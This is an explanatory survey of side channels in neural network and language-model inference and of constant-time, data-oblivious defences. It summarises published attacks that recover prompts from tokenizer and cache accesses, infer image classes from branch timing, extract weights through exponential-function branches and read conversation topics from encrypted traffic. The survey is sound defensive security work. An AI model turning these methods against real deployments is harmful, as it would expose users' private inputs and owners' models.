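# Data-oblivious and input-independent execution for neural network inference

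## What does it mean for inference not to depend on its input?

Inference means running a trained neural network on new input, such as a photograph to classify or a question to a chatbot. It is *data-oblivious* if someone who watches the machine or times its replies learns nothing about the input beyond facts that are already public, such as its length. The idea comes from cryptography, where for about twenty years programmers have written code whose branches and memory accesses do not depend on the secret key.

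A program's *trace* is everything an observer can record about its execution besides its output, such as how long it runs, which memory addresses it reads, and the sizes of the messages it sends. A *side channel* is a way of inferring a secret from the trace.

### Constant-time programming

The standard example is a password check, which Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) also use. A simple program compares the guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It runs longer when more of the leading characters are correct, so anyone who can time it can work out the password character by character. The fix is to compare every character every time and check the result only at the end.

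Timing attacks on cryptographic software go back to 1996, according to Brumley (2026), in *SoK: The Constant Time Model*. The defensive rules took shape between 2004 and 2006, after Daniel Bernstein, Colin Percival and others showed that a processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, gives away which table entries a cryptographic program has read. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Let's DOIT*, list three:

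1. No branch may depend on a secret.
2. No memory address may depend on a secret.
3. No instruction whose running time varies with its operands may work on a secret.

The rule about addresses is the hardest to follow in neural network inference, and the cipher AES shows why the rule exists. AES replaces each byte with another from a public 256-byte table, which fills four cache lines on most processors. (A cache line, usually 64 bytes, is the unit in which data moves between memory and cache.) The position that the program reads in the table is secret. By Intel's count, someone who learns only which of the four lines a lookup touched gains two bits of information about the key, and many such observations may reveal all of it. To prevent this, the program can read the whole table in the same order at every lookup and keep only the entry it needs. A language model also looks up words in a table,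 often one with more than a hundred thousand rows.

"Constant-time" is a misleading name. In *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) point out that the discipline governs how data flows through a program, not measured time. A constant-time program takes longer on a long message than on a short one, and two runs on the same message may take different amounts of time because something else was using the processor. This variation is acceptable as long as none of it depends on the secret.

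### What counts as public

To make this exact, write x for the input, T(x) for the trace and L(x) for the information about x that may become public. In the version that Conoly and colleagues use, the trace lists every address the program reads or writes and the outcome of every branch, but not the values it reads or writes. A deterministic program is oblivious with respect to L if

for all x and x′: L(x) = L(x′) implies T(x) = T(x′).

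Equivalently, there is a single function f such that T(x) = f(L(x)) for every x. Anybody who knows L(x) could write out the trace without running the program, so watching it run reveals nothing more. Conoly and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a user name, which may leak, and a passphrase, which may not. The trace must equal f(user name), with the same f for all passphrases. If each passphrase could have its own f, every program would satisfy the condition, because f could have the passphrase built in.

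Some programs make random choices, so their traces can change from run to run even on the same input. Oblivious RAM, for instance, keeps reshuffling stored data so that the addresses reveal how many lookups took place but not which items they fetched. The definition therefore has to compare probability distributions of traces instead of single traces. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation oblivious if no observer with bounded computing power can tell apart the access patterns of two inputs of the same length. Under a looser definition, a designer can promise to keep the observer's *advantage* below some small ε. The advantage in deciding whether a statement is true is the probability of answering "yes" when it is true, minus the probability of answering "yes" when it is false. It runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for always answering correctly.

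The strength of the guarantee depends on L. If L(x) = x, the whole input counts as public, so the definition protects nothing and every deterministic program meets it. If L is constant, the program's observable behavior must be the same for a one-word question and a thousand-page document.

A dispute in October 2025 over BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, concerned this choice. The time BoringSSL took to load certain private keys varied with their length in bytes. Benjamin (2025), in *Re: BoringSSL private key loading is not constant time*, replied for the project that no program could avoid this, since allocating memory for a key reveals how much memory the key takes. The fault lay in the test keys, which lacked the leading zeros that the standard requires to bring every private key on the curve P-384 to 48 bytes. The length can safely be public only when this padding makes all keys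 equally long, because otherwise it reveals information about the secret. Brumley still counts the behaviour as a vulnerability, since both BoringSSL and its older relative OpenSSL accept the malformed keys.

TENNOR, a system for training very wide neural networks on a machine that the user does not trust, treats the positions of the non-zero input features as public and hides only their values. If each feature stands for a word, this reveals which words occur in the text. To hide the positions too, Qu and colleagues describe an extra first stage that computes on every feature, zero or not. They found that it would add at most 0.07% to the running time of each training batch. Stronger guarantees usually add more than this.

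### A branch turned into arithmetic

Suppose a program must set r to x if a secret bit b is 1, and to y if b is 0. The values b, x, y and r are stored at memory addresses 10, 20, 30 and 40. The program can use an ordinary "if" statement or compute r = b·x + (1 − b)·y.

| Secret bit | Trace with "if" | Trace with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | read 10, branch taken, read 20, write 40 | read 10, read 20, read 30, write 40 |
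| b = 0 | read 10, branch not taken, read 30, write 40 | read 10, read 20, read 30, write 40 |

With x = 7 and y = 3, the formula gives 1·7 + 0·3 = 7 in the upper row and 0·7 + 1·3 = 3 in the lower row, both correct. The "if" reveals b through both the branch and the address the program reads next. The arithmetic version produces the same trace for both values of b.

The program must fetch, and if necessary compute, both x and y although it needs only one. In RSA decryption, for example, the simple method squares a running product for every bit of the key and multiplies it by a number a only where the bit is 1, averaging 1.5 multiplications per bit. Intel's constant-time version always multiplies by (a − 1)·b + 1, which is the same selection formula with x = a and y = 1, and needs three multiplications per bit.

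In practice, programmers often use a processor instruction instead of the formula. On x86 processors, the CMOV instruction copies a value or leaves it alone, depending on a flag. *OLIVE* (2022), a system for combining model updates from many users inside an enclave, builds its oblivious "move" and "swap" from this instruction. With either method, programmers still need to check the compiled machine code, because some processors multiply faster when an operand is small, and compilers can undo such protections, as *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) found.

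Neural networks contain selections of this kind. For example, the common activation function ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. This is the formula with y = 0 and b indicating whether x is positive.

### How inference runs

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer turns the text into token numbers, and an embedding table turns each number into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention stage combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward stage multiplies each vector by a large matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token.

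Generation has two phases, as *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, until it emits a special token that ends the sequence. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache.

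Most of the arithmetic in neural network inference is close to oblivious. An ordinary matrix multiplication uses every weight in the same order whatever the input vector contains. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) therefore assume that the time for one step of computation depends only on its shape (how many tokens and sequences it holds and how much context each has), plus noise unrelated to the content of the cache. This assumption holds for the dense models they studied but fails for *mixture-of-experts* models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks according to the token's content.

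Execution depends on the input mainly in the operations outside the matrix multiplications and in optimizations that skip parts of those multiplications. The tokenizer and the embedding lookup read memory addresses that depend on the words. Some software skips the weights of neurons whose output is zero, and which neurons those are depends on the text. The answer stops when the model emits its end token, so its length depends on the content. A designer can exclude the length from the definition by declaring it public, but an observer may then learn whether the model replied with a refusal or an essay.

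Servers also share work among customers by grouping waiting requests into *batches* and running them together in steps. vLLM, a widely used serving program, handles up to 2,048 tokens per step by default on the graphics processor that Sun and Xiao tested. If work is waiting, it starts the next step as soon as the previous one ends. It can also store results for the beginnings of prompts in a *prefix cache*, in blocks of 16 tokens, so a later prompt with the same beginning skips that part of prefill. Such optimizations improve average performance by doing less work in some cases than in others, and *CacheSolidarity* (2026) identifies that variability as the source of the side channels.

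### What an enclave hides

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a region of memory that the processor encrypts and makes inaccessible to all other software, including the operating system and the cloud operator's tools. A *confidential virtual machine* extends this protection to a whole virtual machine; Intel's version is called TDX. The processor can also prove to a remote user which program is running inside, so the user can verify it before sending data over an encrypted connection.

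The cloud operator, or *host*, still runs the rest of the machine. It decides when the virtual machine gets processor time, supplies its memory, fetches its disk blocks and shares caches with it. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) measured what a malicious host could learn from this position on three Intel server processors. The host could record which 4-kilobyte pages of memory the virtual machine touched, and in what order, and could use the state of the cache to narrow many accesses down to a 64-byte line. Although the memory's contents stayed encrypted, the researchers reconstructed prompts from the tokenizer's memory accesses alone, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Intel's threat model for TDX explicitly excludes side channels of this kind and leaves protection against them to whoever writes the software inside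 the virtual machine.

Early work on oblivious programs for enclaves mostly hid accesses to encrypted storage outside the enclave. This is not enough, because oblivious RAM also needs bookkeeping, such as a list of where each item currently lies. On a user's own computer nobody watches the bookkeeping, but inside an enclave the host does, and an ordinary lookup in that list can reveal which item is being accessed. *Oblix*, a search index for encrypted data, therefore introduced *doubly oblivious* data structures, in which accesses to both internal and external memory are oblivious. Qu and colleagues list contention for hardware that the enclave shares with other programs as a separate source of leakage.

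### Four observers

The trace T(x) is whatever a particular observer can record, so it changes with the observer. The host of an enclave sees the most. Besides pages and cache lines, Jo and colleagues used the order in which a confidential virtual machine requested new memory, and the disk sectors it requested. In the threat model of Botan, a cryptographic library, the host of an older type of Intel enclave can halt the program after every instruction and observe each jump and memory access. The host usually carries the network traffic too.

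A program on the same machine, without the operator's powers, has to rely on the shared cache. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that reads a locally run language model's embedding lookups from the cache. Other activity on the machine left words missing or wrong in the recovered text, and the prompt tokens came out in shuffled order because the model processes them in parallel. The attack used timing and a text-reconstruction method to correct some of these errors.

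Another customer of the same service can observe only the timing, content, error codes and bills of their own requests, not the server's memory. But they can choose when to send those requests. Sun and Xiao found that when the prefix cache let one request skip 1,024 tokens of prefill on an otherwise idle server, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. A customer who sent those 16 requests can tell from their timing that text in the request ahead was already cached, even if the server disguises the timing of that request.

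A listener on the network sees encrypted packets, with their sizes and times. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so the packets' sizes and times reflect the lengths and timing of the tokens.

Services often add noise to defend against the customer and the listener, which blurs the dependence on the input without removing it. The error in an average of many measurements shrinks with the square root of their number, so an observer who can repeat the measurement overcomes ten times the noise with about a hundred times the measurements. Even to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on a single attempt, Sun and Xiao had to add random delays averaging 9 to 16 times the time difference they wanted to hide, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which infers the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic, tested random padding,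 sending five tokens at a time, and injecting dummy packets. Each lowered the classifier's score only from about 98% to between 93% and 95%, where 100% is perfect. Sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals would remove the dependence, apart from the total length, but would slow delivery or waste bandwidth.

A remedy against one observer may do nothing against another. Padding packets does not change the page accesses that the host records. Making a tokenizer's memory addresses independent of secrets does not hide the answer's length from someone watching the network. Giving each account its own prefix cache stops customers from testing what other accounts have sent, but it does not limit what the host can observe. Published security guarantees are also limited to certain attacks. Since 2019, according to Brumley, OpenSSL's security policy has not covered attacks from the same physical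 machine. TENNOR does not cover timing attacks.

The observer may also see finer detail than the designer assumed. From 2005, Intel promoted a technique that let memory addresses depend on secrets as long as they all fell within the same cache lines, because it assumed observers could not tell apart addresses within a line. The CacheBleed attack later recovered an RSA key from small timing differences within lines. Brumley compares several such relaxations of the traditional rules and finds that attackers have eventually exploited all of them.

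## How is a network of fixed size made oblivious in an enclave?

The simplest case is an image classifier that takes pictures of one size and assigns each to one of a fixed list of classes. Every picture passes once through the same layers, so the input size and the number of steps reveal nothing about the picture. A hospital could use such a network in the cloud by sending encrypted scans to an enclave and receiving encrypted diagnoses, and the host could then learn only from the trace. Most research on this case uses SGX, an older type of Intel enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

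### Dense layers

A *dense* layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights w and adds a constant, the bias b, to each result. Its i-th output is

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ

A program computes this with two nested loops, the outer over the outputs i and the inner over the inputs j. Each step reads wᵢⱼ and xⱼ, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total. The addresses depend only on i and j, and the size of the layer determines where the loops stop. With two inputs and two outputs, the program reads w₁₁, x₁, w₁₂, x₂, b₁ and then w₂₁, x₁, w₂₂, x₂, b₂, whether the picture shows an airplane or a horse. It performs the multiplication even when a pixel is black and has the value zero.

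Convolution layers slide a small grid of weights across the image and multiply at every position, again in a fixed order. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) reports that convolution accounts for more than 90% of the computation in many modern networks. Two other common steps, batch normalization and mean-pooling, also need no branches. Batch normalization rescales values using constants from training, and mean-pooling replaces each small window of values with its average.

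### The branches that remain

The exceptions are short pieces of code that compare a value with something and act on the result.

| Operation | Usual code | What an observer of the branches learns |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | if x ≤ 0, write 0 | which neurons are active |
| HardTanh, which limits values to the range −1 to 1 | if x < −1, write −1; if x > 1, write 1 | which values fell outside the range |
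| Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window | if x > largest so far, replace it | where in the window each new maximum appeared |
| Final choice of class | if score > best so far, replace it and note the class | which class won |

The last row describes the most direct leak. Suppose four classes have the scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.25. The program finds a new best score at the first and second classes and none after that, so anyone who sees which branches it takes knows that the answer is class two.

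Grover and colleagues call these *assign-or-nothing* branches, because the program either assigns one value or does nothing. They found the pattern in 15 of the 18 activation functions in Torch, the machine-learning library they studied, and in all three of its max-pooling functions. Running both sides to hide which one applies adds almost no work, because one side is empty and the other is a single copy. To replace "if x < y, set x to y", the program loads both values into processor registers, which the host cannot see, and compares them. A conditional move then overwrites x with y if x is smaller, and the program writes x back to memory in either case.

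### The first oblivious learning algorithms

Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*. To let several organizations pool their data in an enclave, they rewrote five methods by hand: neural networks, support vector machines, k-means clustering, decision trees and matrix factorization. Their basic functions include *omove*, which selects one of two values, and *ogreater*, which compares two values. Both wrap the conditional move and use no branches. To read an array at a secret position, their programs scan the whole array, and they sort by comparing elements in an order fixed in advance.

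K-means clustering is an example of such a conversion. The algorithm assigns each data point to the nearest of several cluster centers and updates that cluster's record. If each record lies on its own memory page, the host can count how many points join each cluster, and these counts may be sensitive for medical or financial data. The oblivious version goes through every record for each point but changes only one, so the work grows with the number of clusters. Decision trees pose a similar problem because each comparison determines which part of the tree the program reads next.

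Neural networks needed much less change. Grover and colleagues report that obliviousness added about 0.3% to the running time of the 2016 network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Encryption and the enclave increased running time by up to 91%, depending on the algorithm.

### PRIVADO

The 2016 programs required an expert to rewrite each algorithm. Grover and colleagues wanted to automate this rewriting for neural networks and began by testing whether the few remaining branches were worth hiding. They used a small dense network that classified MNIST digits with 99% accuracy and a convolutional network, LeNet, that reached 79% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

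For each neuron in the last ReLU layers, the observer recorded only whether the branch had run. The observer then trained a simple statistical classifier on the traces of 10,000 pictures it had submitted, and used it to predict the class of other encrypted pictures. The predictions were right 97% of the time for MNIST and 71% for CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The attack came close to the accuracy of the networks themselves because pictures of the same class tend to activate the same neurons in the last layers. These figures assume that the observer has the complete sequence of addresses. But the host can see which memory pages are accessed, and this can also expose the branch. In LeNet, one side of the branch touched a page that the other side did not.

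PRIVADO's converter treats the image, the weights and the biases as secret. It traces them through the library's source code and replaces each branch that depends on them with conditional moves. It does not change branches that depend only on public facts, such as the size of a layer. This conversion has to happen once per library. A second tool takes a trained model in a standard file format and produces an enclave program with only the parts of the library that the model needs, which reduces the amount of trusted code by about a third on average. The weights do not change, so the accuracy stays the same.

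The source analysis can miss branches, for example in hand-written assembly code. As a check, Grover and colleagues recorded every instruction and memory address while the networks processed their test images. Before the conversion, the traces for images of an airplane and a horse diverged at the ReLU branch. After it, they found no differences between the traces in any of the networks. This is good evidence for those networks and images, but not a proof for all inputs.

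Across 11 networks, PRIVADO was on average 17.18% slower than the same network outside an enclave. Very little of this came from obliviousness, as the times for a single picture show:

| Network | Outside the enclave | In the enclave | In the enclave, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.49 s | 0.38 s | 0.387 s |
| ResNet-50 | 4.51 s | 6.19 s | 6.207 s |
| DenseNet | 3.08 s | 5.60 s | 5.639 s |
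| AlexNet | 0.99 s | 1.88 s | 1.885 s |

The conditional moves added about 1% to running time on average. The rest of the change in running time depended on memory. The enclave had about 90 megabytes of usable memory, and larger networks had to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out. The six networks that exceeded the limit ran 46% slower on average than outside the enclave. The five that fit ran 18% faster than outside, because the enclave's software kit had a quicker memory allocator. The average slowdown across all eleven networks was 17.18%, which is not representative of either group.

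PRIVADO's guarantee covers memory addresses but not timing, which Grover and colleagues explicitly exclude. They suggest combining PRIVADO with existing defenses against timing attacks. They also treat the network's architecture as public.

### Timing a max-pooling layer

An observer who cannot see any addresses may still detect these branches from the time they take. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the ordinary version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on a processor without an enclave. PyTorch's max-pooling code contained the branch from the table above. The program updates its maximum four times for a window with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 but only once for 4, 3, 2, 1, although the result is 4 in both cases. The total number of updates across all windows differs between kinds of pictures.

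The researchers compared the median running times of pairs of classes. On an Intel Xeon processor, they could tell apart 43 of the 45 pairs in CIFAR-10 and 4,767 of the 4,950 pairs in CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. When they timed the layers separately, they could tell apart all 45 CIFAR-10 pairs using one of the two max-pooling layers and 44 using the other. When they replaced max-pooling with mean-pooling, they could tell apart fewer than half using the pooling layers.

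Shukla and colleagues counted two classes as distinguishable if the number of runs in which one was slower differed from half the runs by at least two. With ten independent runs, about a third of all pairs would pass this lenient test by chance even if their true times were identical. This probably explains much of the distinguishability they found in layers without any known leak.

The classifier they trained on these times is stronger evidence, since it identified the correct class in 99.35% of cases. But each prediction used 100 different pictures of the same class, each timed 500 times with a clock inside the program that ran the network. A customer who times a single picture over the internet would learn far less. The result shows that the running time depends on the class, which violates the definition of obliviousness, but not that anyone can identify one person's picture from one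 reply.

As a fix, Shukla and colleagues changed the code to perform the same number of assignments for every window. The classifier's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The two max-pooling layers still had 25 and 16 distinguishable pairs, which may be mostly chance for the reason above. Meta, which develops PyTorch, acknowledged the report as valid and said it might make changes.

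However, the fix does not meet the constant-time rules. It puts the old maximum and the new value in a two-element array, then uses the result of the comparison as the index to read. This removes the branch but makes a memory address depend on the secret. The two elements are only a few bytes apart, so they will usually share a cache line, but CacheBleed defeated cryptographic software that also allowed secret-dependent accesses within a cache line. A conditional move between registers avoids the problem.

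### The weights are secret too

So far, only the picture has been secret. The owner of the network may also want to hide its weights, which can be expensive to train. The trace must then be the same for any two pictures and for any two networks with the same architecture. The observer here can be a customer who both chooses the inputs and controls the machine.

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), Spielman, Oswald and colleagues recovered weights under these conditions. They targeted activation functions that use the exponential function eˣ, such as sigmoid, which is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and tanh. The code that evaluates eˣ contains conditions, although Grover and colleagues had considered sigmoid and tanh harmless because their formulas contain none. The version in SGX's standard library has 11 ways to return a result. For instance, if x is above about 88.72, the result is too large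 for a 32-bit number, and the function stops early.

Spielman and colleagues halted the enclave after every instruction, which let them count the instructions that each neuron's activation function used. From the count, they could tell which range the neuron's weighted sum fell into. At the boundary between two ranges, the sum is a known number, which gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. Enough of these equations determine all the weights and the bias.

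The main target was a network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs, running in an enclave under a small version of Google's TensorFlow library. Its first layer had 100 neurons that used eˣ directly as their activation function. The researchers recovered all 1,200 of this layer's weights and biases with an average error below 1%, though a few values were much further off. This took about 20 runs per parameter, or some 24,000 in total. Earlier methods of copying a model from its answers need around 100 queries per parameter and access to the output probabilities, which this attack does not require.

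Deeper layers were harder to recover. In a second, smaller network that used sigmoid, the researchers recovered the first layer but only partial information about the second. A sigmoid neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot set the sums in the next layer to arbitrary values. The demonstration is therefore limited to small dense networks and mainly to first layers, but the kind of branch it exploits is common in library code for activation functions.

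Spielman and colleagues surveyed several common libraries. PyTorch's sigmoid was unsafe because it called the system's ordinary exponential function. TensorFlow's sigmoid on standard processors was safe because it used a mathematics library that processes many numbers at once and avoids branches for speed. PyTorch's softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only on processors that support certain vector instructions. A program in an enclave often has to rely on the operating system to detect that support, so a malicious host could falsely report that it is missing and make the program use the unsafe version.

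ReLU in the small TensorFlow library was not designed to be safe, and its safety depended on the compiler. From the same source code, the compiler produced instructions without a branch under the default settings and with a branch when optimization was switched off. Even code without branches may take longer for some numbers than for others, because arithmetic instructions can vary in speed.

Some measures make the attack harder without removing the leak. A service can limit how many queries a customer sends, or rescale extreme inputs. Intel's AEX-Notify, a feature of recent processors that programs can switch on, prevents the host from counting single instructions but still lets it see which pages the program touches. Spielman and colleagues recommend rewriting the functions themselves, as cryptographers have done with their own code. They also note that the problem extends beyond SGX, because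 other researchers have stepped through confidential virtual machines one instruction at a time on both AMD and Intel processors.

### Writing by hand or converting automatically

*Making Your Program Oblivious* (Alam and Chen, 2023) compares ways of producing such code for SGX. A programmer can find and replace the sensitive parts by hand, or a compiler can try to do so automatically. The program can also be turned into a *circuit*, a fixed sequence of logical operations that all run whatever the input. Or the programmer can use a framework that already moves its data obliviously and write only a few short functions.

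Hand-written code performed best overall. For edit distance, which measures how much two strings differ, it ran nearly as fast as unprotected code. Sorting large blocks of data obliviously took about ten times as long as ordinary sorting. In most tests, circuits were orders of magnitude slower than hand-written code because they unroll every loop, execute both sides of every branch, and scan a whole array to read one element.

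The extra code was short, but writing it required judgment. Edit distance needed 28 additional lines and k-means clustering needed 24, and each had four sensitive places to find. With the framework, k-means needed six lines and had one sensitive place, but such frameworks suit only certain kinds of data processing. Alam and Chen could not measure the compilers because they found no stable open-source version of any. They also did not test a neural network, so their results are more informative about the general overhead of each approach than about inference.

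*OBFUSCURO* (Ahmad, Joe and colleagues, 2019) aims to hide the program itself as well as its data, a more ambitious goal than PRIVADO's. Its compiler cuts the program into 64-byte blocks, the size of a cache line, and keeps both code and data in oblivious RAM. To run a block, the system copies it from the oblivious RAM to one fixed location and executes it there. Each block makes exactly one data access, also at a fixed location, with a dummy access if it needs none, so every block looks the same to an observer of the addresses.

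Obfuscuro also tries to hide the total running time. The user sets a number of blocks in advance, and a program that finishes early runs dummy blocks until it reaches that number. In a test with a limit of 30,000 blocks, the running times of different programs largely overlapped but were not identical, so repeated measurements might still distinguish them. The limit must cover the longest possible run, because the system stops the program at that point even if the calculation is incomplete.

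This protection made small test programs run 83 times slower on average. Ahmad and colleagues estimated a 51-fold slowdown for a version that keeps part of the oblivious RAM's working data in processor registers, which their hardware could not fully support. OpenSSL ran 16 to 57 times slower.

Obfuscuro treats every instruction in the program as a possible leak. PRIVADO could keep its overhead to about 1% because almost all of an image network's code is already oblivious, and the exceptions follow one pattern that a tool can recognize. An image network also does the same amount of work for every picture, so its runs all take about the same time and need little padding.

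### What changes with a language model

Making memory accesses independent of the input is therefore largely an engineering task for an image network of fixed size. The programmer has to include the math library in the conversion and check the compiler's output. Language models consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications, but several assumptions behind this result do not hold for them.

Grover and colleagues examined several activation functions and found no memory access whose position depended on a secret. PRIVADO's converter replaces only branches, so it would leave a language model's embedding lookup exposed, because the position that lookup reads depends on the input token.

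PRIVADO's networks also used all their weights for every image. To follow the same fixed pattern, a language model that skips inactive neurons or whole sub-networks would have to do the computation it was designed to avoid.

Language models also run the exponential function far more often than image classifiers do. An image classifier typically uses softmax once, at the end, while a standard language model uses it in the attention stage of every layer. Spielman and colleagues include softmax, tanh and GELU among the language model functions that rely on the exponential, but they did not attack a language model.

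The amount of work is no longer fixed either, because answers differ in length. Under a fixed limit like Obfuscuro's, a service that allows answers of up to 2,000 tokens would have to perform 2,000 steps even for a one-word reply.

Finally, Grover and colleagues tested PRIVADO with nothing else running in the enclave. They tried small batches whose sizes they chose themselves, and found that SqueezeNet lost its speed advantage at three images per batch because the batch no longer fit in the enclave's memory. But when a language-model service batches different customers' requests, one customer's input can affect the timing of another's answer even if every layer is oblivious.

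## Do processors and compilers keep the timing constant?

Replacing branches with conditional moves, as PRIVADO does, fixes the order of a program's instructions and memory accesses, but how long each instruction takes still depends on the processor. The compiler can also bring the branches back.

### Instructions with guaranteed timing

For many years, programmers learned which instructions take longer for some values than for others from measurements or scattered documentation, neither of which covered future processors. A mistake about timing can be serious. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues recount that in the KyberSlash vulnerability, a single division instruction on a secret number was enough to reveal a private key. Processor designers now publish lists of instructions with guaranteed timing.

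| | Intel | Arm | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) | Data Independent Timing (DIT) | Zkt for single numbers, Zvkt for vectors |
| What turns it on | the operating system | any program | always on, if the processor has it |
| Changes to the list by 2025 | none | repeated removals | none |

According to Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022), the values a listed instruction works on do not affect its timing or that of other instructions when the processor is in Data Operand Independent Timing Mode. The address an instruction loads from can still leak, so code still needs to follow the constant-time rules in this mode.

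Intel's main processors from generations before Ice Lake behave as if the mode were always on. From Ice Lake onward, software has to request the mode, except inside an SGX enclave, where the processor applies it automatically. A confidential virtual machine under TDX has its own setting for the mode.

Even in this mode, certain values can delay some integer vector multiplications by up to one cycle on processors from Skylake to Alder Lake. Intel doubts that anyone could observe this delay in ordinary use, but provides a setting that prevents it. One of the affected instructions, PMADDUBSW, multiplies 8-bit integers and adds neighboring products, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication in networks that use 8-bit numbers.

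Arm similarly guarantees instruction timing only when its data-independent timing mode is on. In that mode, Arm's *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2024) requires that the time of every load and store be independent of the data moved, and that the time of certain arithmetic instructions be independent of their inputs. The current wording, in Arm's *AArch64 dit* (2026), refers more generally to sequences of listed instructions. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues compared versions of the list since 2020 and found that Arm had removed instructions at least six times. A program that followed the rules when it was written may therefore have no timing guarantee on a later processor.

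Neither Intel's nor Arm's mode is on by default. In 2023, Linux kernel developers discussed whether to change this (Corbet, 2023, *Constant-time instructions and processor optimizations*). They had already enabled Arm's mode for the kernel's own code. Eric Biggers wanted to do the same with Intel's, arguing that cryptography was otherwise generally unsafe on the latest Intel processors. After discussions within Intel, Dave Hansen replied that the mode was not designed to stay on all the time and would deprive systems of future optimizations. Intel expects the mode to slow down future processors more than current ones.

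### Floating-point arithmetic

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues extracted the instructions with data-independent timing from Intel's documentation and found no floating-point operations, division or bit rotation among them. RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024) also excludes floating-point operations, explaining that standard cryptography has little use for them. In *Query on progress of FN-DSA*, a mailing-list thread started by DannyNiu (2025), Samuel Lee of Microsoft wrote that no widespread processor architecture guarantees constant-time floating-point arithmetic.

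Most cryptographic software can avoid these operations by working with integers. But a neural network usually stores its weights and intermediate values as floating-point numbers, so nearly all the arithmetic it performs on a secret input has no timing guarantee. A program can imitate floating-point arithmetic with integer instructions, but PQShield's *Falcon without floating-point* reports that the constant-time version is about 20 times slower than floating-point hardware. That slowdown may be tolerable for an occasional digital signature, but it is hardly practical for a language model, whose work consists mostly of multiplications and additions.

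Many networks can run with 8-bit integers instead, with some loss of accuracy, and Intel's list does cover integer vector multiplication. But such networks often keep softmax and other sensitive steps in floating point. The guarantees also apply to processor cores, not to the graphics processors that run most large models.

Even without a guarantee, ordinary floating-point addition and multiplication tend to take constant time on current hardware, as Taylor Campbell pointed out in the same thread. In the measurements Campbell cited, all the timing variation in these two operations came from unusual inputs: infinities, NaN (not-a-number) values, and *subnormal* numbers.

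Some processors take longer to handle subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero. A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of binary digits times a power of two, and normally chooses the exponent so that the first digit is 1. The smallest positive 32-bit number of this form is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Subnormal numbers lie between this and zero. Their exponent cannot go any lower, so their digits start with zeros. These processors need a slower procedure for them because their fast circuits expect a leading 1. Andrysco, Nötzli and colleagues report in *Towards Verified, Constant-time Floating Point Operations* that the time of some floating-point instructions can vary by a factor of up to about a hundred. Attackers have used such differences to break the privacy protections of web browsers.

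Softmax can produce subnormal numbers. It usually subtracts the largest score from every score, then applies eˣ. A score 80 below the largest gives an ordinary number, e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. A score 90 below gives about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which is subnormal, and a score 110 below gives a result so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The input determines which case occurs. Many processors have a setting that replaces subnormals with zero, which removes this difference and rarely affects the network's answer.

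Division is harder to make constant-time. Al Martin, another participant in the thread, wrote that a floating-point division can take up to about 70 cycles, compared with 2 to 4 for an addition or multiplication. The processor can finish some divisions early, for example when the divisor is a power of two. To keep the timing constant, it would have to make every division as slow as the slowest, which Martin considers impractical. De Almeida Braga, Fouque and colleagues (2026) also note that floating-point division does not take constant time on many processors.

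Softmax divides by the sum d of the exponentials, but a program can do this without the division instruction. Some processors can look up an approximation r of 1/d, correct to about 8 bits, in a fixed one or two cycles. The program then uses Newton's method to improve the approximation, replacing r with r(2 − dr), which takes only multiplications and a subtraction. For d = 3 and r = 0.33, one step gives 0.33 × (2 − 0.99) = 0.3333, and the next gives 0.33333333. Each step doubles the number of correct digits, so two steps are roughly enough for a 32-bit number, and the program can use the same number of steps for every input.

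Lee was mainly concerned about future processors. A designer could make a processor skip multiplications by 0 or 1 to improve benchmark scores. This would be especially revealing in neural networks that use ReLU, which turns many values into exact zeros. A layer's running time would then indicate how many of its neurons were active, even if the program contained no branches.

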